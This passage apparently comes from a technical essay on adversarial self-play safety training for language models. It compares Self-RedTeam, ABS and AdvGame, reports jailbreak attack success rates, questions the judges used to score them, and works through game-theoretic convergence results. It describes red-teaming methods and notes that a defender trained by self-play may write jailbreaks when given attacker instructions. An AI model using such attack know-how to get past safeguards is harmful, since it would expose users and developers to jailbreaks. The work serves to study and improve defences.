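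However, two separate models would make the same changes, because any attacker should drop prompts that fail and repeat prompts that work. Sharing weights matters only because each role's update also changes the other role. To first order, a defender step of size η changes the attacker's objective by η times the inner product of the two gradients, which measures how far they point in the same direction. If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, each role's update has little effect on the other.

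The equation can't settle how much the two roles interfere in a real model. It leaves out the instructions that tell the model which role to play, and a large network can behave very differently under different instructions. The equation is right if each role learns only from the text it wrote itself, as in Self-RedTeam. Otherwise, the two full gradients would add up to zero, because La Malfa and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the exact negative of the defender's.

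Direct evidence of interference comes from one model family. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, playing the attacker, refused to write 25% of the attacks, compared with about 0.1% for the Qwen models. They suggest that Llama's safety training can "leak" into the attacker role through the shared weights.

Sharing also creates a problem that the game doesn't measure. The game rewards writing good jailbreaks, so the finished defender has practised writing them, and anyone who gives it the attacker's instructions may get more of them.

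### Separately trained players

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) as a remedy. ABS freezes the original model and trains two small sets of additional weights, one for each role, using Self-RedTeam's instructions and judge. They gave attackers trained with ABS and with Self-RedTeam 100 harmful requests to disguise, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the target's reply gave substantial harmful help.

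| Attacker and target | 3B models | 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam attacker, original model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS attacker, original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS attacker, Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The last two rows, from their tournament, can't show which attacker is stronger because the attackers faced different defenders. The gap could come from stronger ABS attackers, weaker Self-RedTeam defenders or both. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because the target is the same, and they favour ABS by margins too large to be chance.

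Even so, the methods differ in more than the weights, since ABS also used higher learning rates and a different setting for the drift penalty. At 3B, part of the gap arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an actual attack.

If shared weights were seriously weakening the attacker, separating them should also produce better defenders. At 3B, it did so on all seven tests of resistance to harmful requests that La Malfa and colleagues report. At 14B, Self-RedTeam did better than ABS on five of the seven. It let through 5.6% of HarmBench's adversarial attacks, against 9.3% for ABS. ABS did better on StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, and on the DAN jailbreaks, where it let through 44.6% against 46.7%. One ABS run at 7B also collapsed into nonsense. The attacker comparisons don't include the 14B models, so it is unclear whether ABS's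 attackers were still stronger at that size.

### Safety training as a general-sum game

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* also separates the two players, but it changes the payoffs too. It argues that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. The defender then learns little about real attacks.

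The paper's method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. It rewards the defender for steering harmful requests towards something safe and complying with benign ones. Gibberish helps neither player. This makes the game general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

This is a reasonable way to get more useful attacks, but the proof of Theorem 1 only works if the attacker gains whenever the defender loses. In a general-sum game, a prompt can hurt the defender without helping the attacker, so an equilibrium doesn't limit the defender's worst case.

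Suppose the attacker can send an ordinary request for bomb instructions or an odd version that makes the chatbot reply with a hateful rant. The attacker gets a point only if the chatbot gives the instructions.

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request (always sent) | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Odd version (never sent) | Hateful rant | −1 | 0 |

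This is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by sending the odd version and the defender gains nothing by fixing a reply it never has to give. Yet the defender's worst case is −1, the lowest score in the game. If the game were zero-sum, the rant would earn the attacker a point, so the attacker would switch to the odd version and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

AdvGame's drift penalty partly fixes this. With the penalty, the best attacker gives at least a tiny probability to every text the reference model could write, so at an exact equilibrium the defender needs a best reply to each one, as in MAGIC. But a defender can be extremely close to equilibrium and still fail every time on a prompt the attacker almost never sends, whereas low exploitability in a zero-sum game would rule out such a failure.

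### What improved AdvGame's results

AdvGame's measured results are much better than Self-RedTeam's. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports these attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, including three runs that each left out one part of the method:

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
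| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

In the full AdvGame method, the judge picks the better of two replies, and a moving average of recent weights generates the training texts instead of the latest weights. Removing either feature hurt results more than stopping the attacker from improving did, and without the averaging, AdvGame was worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. When the attacker learned only the format, there was hardly any game, but that run still beat Self-RedTeam on all three tests. None of these runs restores the zero-sum payoff, so they don't show whether changing the payoff helped.

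The improvement carried over to some adaptive attacks. PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam, while TAP succeeded 10.0% and 40.3% of the time, respectively. AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, which can produce unreadable text (25.3% versus 23.4%). According to the paper, the defence is aimed at natural-language attacks. Its drift penalty keeps the attacker close to such text.

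AdvGame worked less well with Llama 3.1 8B. The DAN jailbreaks still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%, and the share of jailbreak-like benign prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. The paper attributes the drop in compliance to a weaker Llama attacker that covered fewer kinds of benign prompt.

### The guarantee is only as good as the judge

Even if the two games matched perfectly, equilibrium would protect only against what the judge scores as harm. Suppose WildGuard misclassifies a cleverly worded harmful request as benign and also misses the harm in the answer. The defender then scores a + b for the harmful answer and a − b for refusing. A defender at equilibrium can't refuse this prompt, because refusing earns less than the maximum score. Training doesn't push the attacker to find such prompts either, since the attacker loses points when the judge rates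 the reply well. Further training in this game therefore wouldn't fix the problem.

The judge also scores only part of what the model writes. Self-RedTeam's private reasoning doesn't count towards the score, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a product that shows the reasoning to users. In their safety tests, Liu and colleagues also cut each answer to 512 tokens before judging it, so the tests would miss any harm after that point.

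They do give evidence that the model wasn't merely exploiting WildGuard. On the usual test suite, Qwen2.5-7B trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures. Adaptive attacks, which other models judged, also succeeded less often.

But results can change a lot with the judge and the test setup. Three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B on DAN jailbreaks before and after Self-RedTeam training:

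| Tested by | Original model | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 61.3% | 42.3% |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | 36.3% | 36.3% |

The last team used GPT-4o as the judge and asked it whether the reply was harmful, not whether it was a refusal. Their setup may have differed in other ways, so the judge may not explain the whole discrepancy. On HarmBench's adversarial prompts, the team found about as large an improvement as Liu and colleagues reported.

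AdvGame's experiments show that a judge's scores during training can be misleading. When the judge scored replies one at a time, the validation curves for both players looked better than with paired comparisons, but attacks on HarmBench succeeded three times as often. The two sets of curves came from different judges, so the higher scores weren't evidence that the model was safer.

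## Work out whether the update rule converges

Even if the trained game matches the theorem, the guarantee holds only if training ends at or near the equilibrium. Developers tend to infer this from their training curves. For example, *RvB* (2026) hardens AI systems by having a red team and a blue team respond to each other repeatedly. As training went on, the defence stopped more attacks and attacking took more resources. The paper concludes that the system moves towards a "practical equilibrium", but concedes that a formal Nash equilibrium "remains theoretically elusive". The three-attack game also had an excellent training curve, but it never got closer to equilibrium.

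Theorists have studied learning rules in zero-sum games since 1951, so an evaluator can often look up whether a given rule converges. Most convergence results apply to the average strategy, but developers usually deploy the last iterate.

### A game with two numbers

In the simplest example, one player picks a number x, the other picks a number y, and the payoff is x × y. The first player wants a low payoff and the second wants a high one. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because when either number is 0, the other player can't change the payoff.

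Suppose both players improve their numbers at the same time with small gradient steps of size η. The updates are

x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²) × (x² + y²).

The players therefore spiral away from the equilibrium, and each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²), wherever they start. With η = 0.1, the distance grows about 1.6-fold in 100 steps and 145-fold in 1,000.

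Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. If the step size shrinks over time as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance from equilibrium keeps growing but never quite doubles, and the players keep circling. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, they go round a closed loop.

The average of all positions so far looks better at first. With a starting distance of 1 and η = 0.1, it is 0.26 away from the equilibrium after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 1.44 away, farther than the start, because the later loops are so large. Averaging works much better for probabilities, which can't grow without limit because they stay between 0 and 1.

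### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest of these rules, fictitious play, in 1951 as a way to compute the value of a zero-sum game. In every round, each player chooses a best response to the mix of moves the opponent has made so far. That same year, Julia Robinson proved that these mixes converge to equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, as Krishna and Sjöström recount in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1995).

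In the three-attack game, the attacker's best response is the attack that the defender has defended against least often, and the defender's best response is to defend against the most common attack. The table shows what happens if both start with number 1, move at the same time and break ties in favour of the lower number.

| Rounds played | Times the defender used defences 1, 2 and 3 | Worst case of the average strategy | Worst case of the current defence |
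|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3, 5, 2 | 53% | 65% |
| 100 | 35, 39, 26 | 49.4% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 347, 333, 320 | 45.8% | 65% |

The average strategy's performance slowly approaches the game's value of 45%. The current defence never improves, because it is always a single defence. The cycle also slows down, and by round 1,000 the attacker repeats one attack for about 75 rounds before moving on. A team that watched for a few dozen rounds could easily think that play had settled.

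### Regret and the average strategy

A player's regret is how much better it would have done, on average per round, by always playing the single move that was best in hindsight. An update rule is no-regret if this regret shrinks towards zero (or below) whatever the opponent does. If both players use such rules in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium.

The proof is short. Let V be the average success rate over all the rounds actually played.

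- The attacker's regret is the success rate of its best single attack against the defender's average strategy, minus V.
- The defender's regret is V minus the success rate of the attacker's average strategy against the best single defence.

Adding the two regrets cancels V and leaves the gap between what the best attack achieves against the average defender and what the average attacker achieves against the best defence. This gap is the NashConv of the two average strategies. So if each player's regret is at most 1 percentage point, the average defender's exploitability is at most 2 points, and its worst case in the three-attack game is at most 47%.

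Multiplicative weights is the best-known no-regret rule. After each round, it multiplies each option's probability by a factor that is larger for options that would have done better, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), Perdomo and Singer apply it to a game where one side picks among n classifiers and an attacker adds noise to the input. They prove that after a number of rounds proportional to ln(n)/δ², both sides have mixtures that come within δ of the game's value.

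The constants in their proof give a bound of about 4 ln(n)/δ² rounds. With three options and payoffs between 0 and 1, getting within 1 percentage point takes about 44,000 rounds. With a million options it takes about 550,000, so the number of rounds depends far more on the precision required than on the number of options. Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam for at most 200 rounds, after which the bound for three options is still 15 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound for a different update rule, so Self-RedTeam may do better, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to get close so soon. The proof also requires the attacker to find a best response in every round, which nobody can guarantee for attacks on a language model.

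Deploying an average strategy would mean keeping every checkpoint and drawing one at random for each reply. A network with averaged weights doesn't generally behave like such a random draw, so these theorems don't support AdvGame's moving average of weights, even though it helped in practice.

### What the last iterate does

In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) asked whether low regret means that play itself settles down. They studied a large family of rules called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every option would have earned, then plays the mix of options with the highest total after subtracting a penalty that usually favours spreading the probabilities out. The family includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient descent.

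Their theorem concerns zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every option, such as the three-attack game. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often, while each player's regret falls in proportion to 1/t. The average strategies converge quickly even though the strategies themselves keep cycling, so an evaluator can't judge from low regret whether the last iterate is any good.

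The proof has two main steps. First, as the players learn, any set of starting points keeps the same volume, measured in the running totals, so it can't shrink to a single point. Second, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, which keeps play from going off to infinity. (In the x × y game with infinitely small steps, the constant is x² + y².) Poincaré's recurrence theorem (1890) then implies that play keeps returning close to where it started.

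This result holds in continuous time, where the steps are infinitely small. Real training takes finite steps, which make convergence worse, as in the x × y game. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that, with finite steps, multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium that uses every option and towards the boundary, where some options have almost no probability. It extends the result to other regularisers and to step sizes that shrink over time. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung) also proves convergence to the boundary for any constant step size.

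*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when a version of multiplicative weights uses random updates, actual play concentrates around deterministic strategies, even in rock-paper-scissors. In the three-attack game, a defender that uses one of its defences only 2% of the time has a worst case of 63.8%, almost as bad as a single fixed defence's. Some modified rules do make the last iterate converge, such as the "optimistic" ones that Daskalakis and Panageas analyse in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), but an evaluator has to check that the developer used one.

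Mertikopoulos and colleagues also show that when no equilibrium uses every option, players drop the options that no equilibrium uses. Bailey and Piliouras prove the same for multiplicative weights in discrete steps. In the three-attack game with the general defence added, the defender's only optimal strategy is to use that defence all the time, so multiplicative weights would converge to it, whereas alternating best responses never reached it.

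So if one defender is best against every attack, as the ideal defender in Self-RedTeam's game would be, a gradual update rule is much more likely to converge. But the theorem applies to finite lists of options, and gradient descent on a neural network may be unable to reach that defender.

### Cycles in games that are not zero-sum

The results about averages depend on the game being zero-sum. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves per player in which fictitious play never converges, even on average. Each player repeats each move for exponentially longer periods, so the latest move always dominates the average. Krishna and Sjöström showed that, in general games, a continuous version of fictitious play that settles into a cycle almost never converges to an equilibrium where both players mix more than two moves.

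This matters for AdvGame, which dropped the zero-sum payoff so that attackers would stop winning with gibberish. Suppose each defence in the three-attack game has one attack that always makes it produce gibberish. Gibberish counts as a failure for the defender but not as a success for the attacker. Each cell gives the attacker's success rate, then the defender's failure rate.

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
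|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5%, 5% | 0%, 100% | 65%, 65% |
| Attack 2 | 65%, 65% | 5%, 5% | 0%, 100% |
| Attack 3 | 0%, 100% | 65%, 65% | 5%, 5% |

The mix of one third each is still an equilibrium, where the attacker succeeds 23% of the time. Continuous fictitious play can instead follow the same loop as turn-taking did in the first training table, using each defence about 3.3 times as long as the one before. By the time the defender switches, the current defence makes up 72% of its history, and the best attack succeeds 47% of the time against the average strategy. If gibberish counted as a win for the attacker, the game would be zero-sum and the average would converge. Nobody has shown that AdvGame cycles like this, and its measured results are good, but the theorems about averages don't cover it.

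In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) study which cycles persist after small disturbances. They draw a graph with a point for every combination of moves and an arrow wherever one player can switch without lowering their own payoff. They prove that if no arrows lead out of a cycle, learning that starts nearby approaches the cycle. The result holds for continuous fictitious play and the continuous version of multiplicative weights. The loop in the gibberish game meets this condition because each of its six combinations has only one outgoing arrow, which leads to the next. For other cycles, they give an efficient test that uses only the payoffs.

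In the original three-attack game, the loop doesn't meet the condition because the attacker has two equally good attacks against each defence, so some arrows lead out of the loop. No zero-sum payoffs could remove the exits from this six-step loop, because the necessary inequalities would require a success rate to be lower than itself.

Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) generated two-player games with random payoffs and looked for best-reply cycles, like the loop in the three-attack game. These cycles predicted when six well-known learning algorithms would fail to converge, and they became dominant as the games got more complicated and more competitive. A safety game is complicated and competitive, but its payoffs aren't random. If one defence tends to work against many attacks, the game could have far fewer cycles than a random one of the same size.

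### Limits that apply to every rule

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no rule in a broad class of smooth update rules, where players adjust without using the other players' payoffs, converges in every game. Most methods for training two models fall in this class, since each model learns from its own reward. Ignoring the other player's payoff is harmless in a zero-sum game, where each player's payoff determines the other's, but not in a general-sum game like AdvGame.

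Milionis and colleagues removed this restriction in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), proving that there is a game in which no continuous learning rule leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, however much the players know. The equilibria in their example form a circle, which isn't convex. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game always form a convex set, so the example can't be zero-sum. An evaluator therefore shouldn't cite this theorem as proof that zero-sum safety training must fail.

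Neural networks add a difficulty that is separate from cycles. The rules above adjust probabilities over a list of options, but training adjusts network weights, and the payoff can depend on the weights in very complicated ways. Theorists therefore usually settle for an approximate local equilibrium.

Finding even a local min-max solution is hard in general. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that it is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for them. They also proved that deciding whether a global solution exists is NP-hard.

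Their hardness result for local solutions allowed the players' constraints to be coupled, so that one player's move could limit the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves that with different constraints for the two players, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear payoffs, such as x × y. But an attacker's weights normally don't restrict which weights the defender may have, so *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) is more relevant. It proves PPAD-hardness when each player has separate limits.

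*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that can only query the payoff and its gradient at chosen points, which is roughly how neural network training works. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in either the required precision or the number of dimensions to find a point where both players' gradients are close to zero (allowing for the limits on their moves). But when a single player minimises a smooth function, gradient descent finds such a point in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the precision.

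The bound on queries doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. The other results show that a problem is at least as hard as everything in PPAD or NP, and no one has proved whether all the problems in those classes have fast algorithms.

But these hardness results are all about the worst case. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) points out that the known hardness proofs for separate constraints use very complicated functions, so a real training problem may be much easier. The results do rule out a general guarantee that gradient training will find even a local equilibrium. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to an equilibrium that is only local.

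### Adversarial training that never settles

Robustness training can fail to converge even when the game has a good equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) analyses the standard method for protecting classifiers against small changes to their input. An attacker finds the changes that most hurt the current classifier, the classifier retrains on the changed data, and these steps repeat.

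The classifier is linear, meaning it takes a weighted sum of the input's features. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if its average is within ε of zero, so the attacker can cancel or reverse what it indicates about the correct label.

Take a feature that averages +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, and let ε = 0.02.

1. The classifier notices that positive values indicate the first class and gives the feature a positive weight.
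2. The attacker shifts the first class down by 0.02, to an average of −0.01, and the second class up to +0.01.
3. The classifier retrains on the shifted data and makes the weight negative.
4. The attacker now shifts the classes the other way, to +0.03 and −0.03, and the classifier makes the weight positive again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. With enough such features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, training never converges.

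Yet the game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. The equilibrium attack that Balcan and colleagues construct is weaker than the one used in training. It shifts each non-robust feature just enough to bring its average to zero, so the classifier can learn nothing from that feature. An attacker that always does as much damage as it can to the current classifier shifts the average past zero.

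They tested this on artificial data with about 2,000 weak features like the one above and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on normal data and 0% under attack. They also trained a classifier directly on its own worst case, using a formula for the attacker's response to any weights. This classifier reached 70% on both, which is about the best possible with the robust feature alone.

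On pictures of handwritten zeros and ones, the direct method had about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and alternating training had about 20%. When the classifier took only one gradient step per round, the two methods were about equally robust, and alternating training got worse with each step added per round. This suggests that a defender that fully adapts to the latest attacker may be less safe than one that adapts a little.

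No such formula exists for attacks on language models, so the direct method can't be used for them. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, but it shows that the existence of a unique, robust equilibrium is no evidence that alternating training will find it.

### Fixes that generalise too little

Training can fail to reach a safe defender even when the defender forgets nothing. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who keeps sending jailbreaks and a trainer who fine-tunes on each one. The trainer keeps all its old data and never forgets a fix, so there is no cycle. Whether training reaches a safe defender depends on how well each fix generalizes to other jailbreaks.

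In their simplest version, prompts are points on a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator goes through p evenly spaced attacks. The trainer can create extra training prompts by shifting the ones it has by multiples of 1/q, and each training prompt also protects everything within a distance ε. The critical distance is

gcd(p, q) / (p × q),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

With p = 5 and q = 3, the critical distance is 1/15, or about 0.067. The five attacks are at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. After seeing the attack at 0, the trainer can add a prompt at 1/3, which is about 0.067 from the attack at 0.4. If ε is 0.08, this prompt blocks the attack at 0.4 before the evaluator sends it, and the trainer can cover all five attacks without seeing them all. If ε is 0.06, the extra prompts never block another attack, so each of the five attacks succeeds once. With a million attacks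 and similarly narrow fixes, the trainer could need a million rounds.

Wang and colleagues then measured how far fixes generalize in real models. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 47 jailbreak prompts and tested them on 2,999 others, sampling ten replies to each. In all three families, refusal rates depended strongly on how close a test prompt was to the nearest training prompt in the model's internal representations. The models still answered nearly all benign requests, so the pattern wasn't caused by a general tendency to over-refuse.

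The experiment used light fine-tuning, few training prompts and a single judge, so larger training runs may well generalise further. But if fixes work only on similar prompts, a developer who has patched every attack on a public list will get an excellent score on that list, whether or not the model can resist other attacks.

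## Measure how cyclic the game is

A game has no cycles if every policy has a single strength and its margin over any opponent is the difference between their strengths. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent could find the best policy in such a game by training against one fixed opponent throughout. An evaluator would therefore want to know how far a game departs from this ideal, which a table of results between existing players partly shows.

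### Splitting a table of results

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split such a table into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Write A_ij for player i's margin over player j, meaning its win rate minus 50%. Player i's rating is its average margin over all n players, counting 0 for itself:

r_i = (A_i1 + A_i2 + … + A_in) / n.

The transitive part of each margin is r_i − r_j, and the cyclic part is whatever remains.

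Their paper includes a real example with three Go programs. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one relying on its value network (which estimates who is winning) and one on its policy network (which proposes moves). The third is a program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. In percentage points, the ratings are

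- value version: (20 − 10) / 3 = 3.3
- policy version: (−20 + 50) / 3 = 10
- Zen: (10 − 50) / 3 = −13.3

| Pairing | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy version against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value version | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

With three players, the cyclic part of every margin is a third of the sum of the margins around the loop. The squares of the two parts, added over all pairings, always equal the sum of the squared margins, so we can also give the cyclic part as a share of that sum, which is 71% here.

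The ratings alone predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Elo, the standard rating system in chess, also gets two wrong. It turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. When Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to these three programs and five others, the ratings gave the policy version a 59% chance against the value version, and the value version a 58% chance against Zen.

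No other ratings would fix this, because the value version would need a higher rating than the policy version, the policy version a higher one than Zen, and Zen a higher one than the value version. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves get the same Elo rating, so Elo gives paper a 50% chance of beating rock, even though paper always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues correctly predicted the winner of all three Go matchups by giving each program two extra numbers that describe its place in the cycle.

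The same method works when the players have different roles. Each attack gets a strength and each defence gets a weakness, both measured relative to the table's average, and the cyclic part is the variation these scores don't explain. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to all two-player games, including those that are not zero-sum.

In the three-attack game, every attack and every defence averages 45%, so the ratings explain none of the variation and all of it is cyclic. Adding the general defence lowers the cyclic share only to 84%, even though the defender's best policy is then always to use that defence. A large cyclic share therefore doesn't mean that the defender has to keep switching at equilibrium.

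### When a cyclic part is not a cycle

A game can also have a cyclic part without containing any cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of such games. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. This game is transitive, with player 1 at the top and player 3 at the bottom. But player 2 beats player 3 so often that it gets the highest rating, 13.3 points to player 1's 3.3, and the cyclic part makes up about a third of the table. Elo also ranks player 2 first.

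Counting actual cycles is therefore useful too. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that if every pair of players has a winner, any cycle includes three players who form a cycle themselves. An evaluator who finds no three-player cycles in such a table can rule out longer ones among the same players.

Chance can also produce cyclic triples. If every result were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would be cycles, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three matches form a loop. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a simple test, which adds the three margins around the loop and compares the sum with its standard error. With 100 games per pairing and no draws, the standard error of the sum is about 9 percentage points. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops more sensitive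 tests and reports substantial, previously unnoticed intransitivity in real data.

These tests check whether the margins add up as ratings require, so a significant result may still come from a transitive game like the one above. Establishing a cycle requires evidence that each of its three wins is more than noise.

### Spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of cycles. These games reward practice, but they also allow many styles of play that counter one another. The top is widest at middling strength. It narrows toward the upper end, where style should matter less because players are better, and toward the lower end, where policies lose to nearly everything.

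They proved that the middle can be extremely wide. In a game with many moves, players can use their early moves to signal their policy, then deliberately win or lose according to any table of results fixed in advance. Tic-tac-toe therefore has a cycle of 47 policies, and Go has one of at least 2^1000. Nobody trying to win would play this way, so the theorem has little bearing on strong play.

Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering to measure the shape. They compute an equilibrium of the table and put every policy the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. They then remove those policies and repeat the process on the rest until none remain. A cluster's position measures strength, and its size measures how cyclic the game is at that strength.

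In the Go example, the equilibrium uses the value version 62.5% of the time, Zen 25% and the policy version 12.5%, so all three are in one cluster. The policy version has the highest rating, but the equilibrium uses it least. A fourth program that lost to all three would be in a separate cluster.

They applied this to nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe where making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, Go and Quoridor on very small boards (two sizes each for Go and Quoridor), and StarCraft II. For the board games, they took about 1,000 policies each from search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. All nine games had the spinning-top shape, but Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, did not. Its clusters kept growing towards the top because strong play requires mixing more and more policies.

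Part of this shape comes from how the policies were chosen. The StarCraft II results come from 900 agents in AlphaStar's training, none of which tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose because all the later ones had trained to beat them. Checkpoints from adversarial safety training would have the same bias, and the oldest ones would make the game look more transitive than it is.

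### How many opponents are enough

The width of the top determines how many opponents an agent needs in its training pool. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the pool contains a complete Nash cluster, any policy that beats every member of the pool must belong to a stronger cluster. If the pool covers only part of the cluster, the new policy may be another member of the same cycle.

They tested this by starting with a pool of the weakest policies and repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest policy that beat the pool on average. In every real game, training cycled when the pool was small, but above a critical size it almost always reached the best policies. No pool was large enough in a purely cyclic game, while a pool of one was sufficient in a game that follows Elo.

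The critical size is hard to know in advance because finding the widest layer would require exploring the whole game. It also depends on where training starts. An agent that starts above the widest layer needs a smaller pool of opponents, so a good starting model can partly replace a large pool. Nobody has measured where today's language models would start in a safety game.

### Chess and Xiangqi

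Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human games. They collected over one billion records from Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month for the years 2013 to 2020. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one policy, and measured the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles through each group.

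Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year and were lower on either side. Simulated training on these tables converged with a pool of 50 or more groups, and the clusters were never much larger than 50.

The method has some serious weaknesses. Each rating group averages over many people, which hides styles that counter each other within the group. Neighbouring groups are almost equally strong, so chance can easily decide which one comes out ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues found that adding random noise to a purely transitive Elo game made its Nash clusters grow significantly.

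Where two groups had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result Elo predicts. This alone could make the spinning top look narrower at its ends, because Elo's predictions never form a cycle and players are scarcest at the lowest and highest ratings.

Bertrand and colleagues instead studied individual players, using 4.7 million Lichess games between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200. They gave each player one score for strength and another for how consistently the player beats weaker opponents. When they kept only pairs with more than 80 games, the fitted pattern was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Their method captures only the largest pattern in the table, so it could miss smaller cycles, but their chess result is consistent with cycles being rare among strong players.

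In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied Xiangqi (Chinese chess) using rating groups and Elo predictions, as the chess study did. They also found the largest clusters at middling ratings, and the most three-way cycles among groups that won 40% to 60% of their matches. They had only a little over 10,000 games, so the results for single pairings must be much noisier than in the chess study.

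They also report a cycle among three checkpoints of a program trained by self-play, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% around the loop. Each pair played at least 100 games. The three margins over 50% add up to 29 points, more than three times the standard error of that sum at 100 games per pair, so a single rating probably can't describe these checkpoints. But the 54% is within one standard error of 50%, and if the true figure is below 50%, there is no cycle.

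Li and colleagues trained their program, JiangJun, against a pool of its earlier versions, weighted by an equilibrium of their results. An opponent trained to beat JiangJun won 8.4% of the time, compared with 25.5% against a program trained by ordinary self-play. We would expect this gap if cycles had weakened the ordinary program, but JiangJun was also much stronger overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cycles.

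### What existing players cannot show

All these measurements depend on which players are in the table. Without Zen, the Go example would contain only the two versions of AlphaGo. A table of two players is always transitive, so the value version would look better. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out that an agent that seems inferior to another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen. They write that, without further assumptions about the game, a finite sample supports no strong conclusions about the whole game. The newly trained attackers that beat superhuman Go programs are an example of such missing players.

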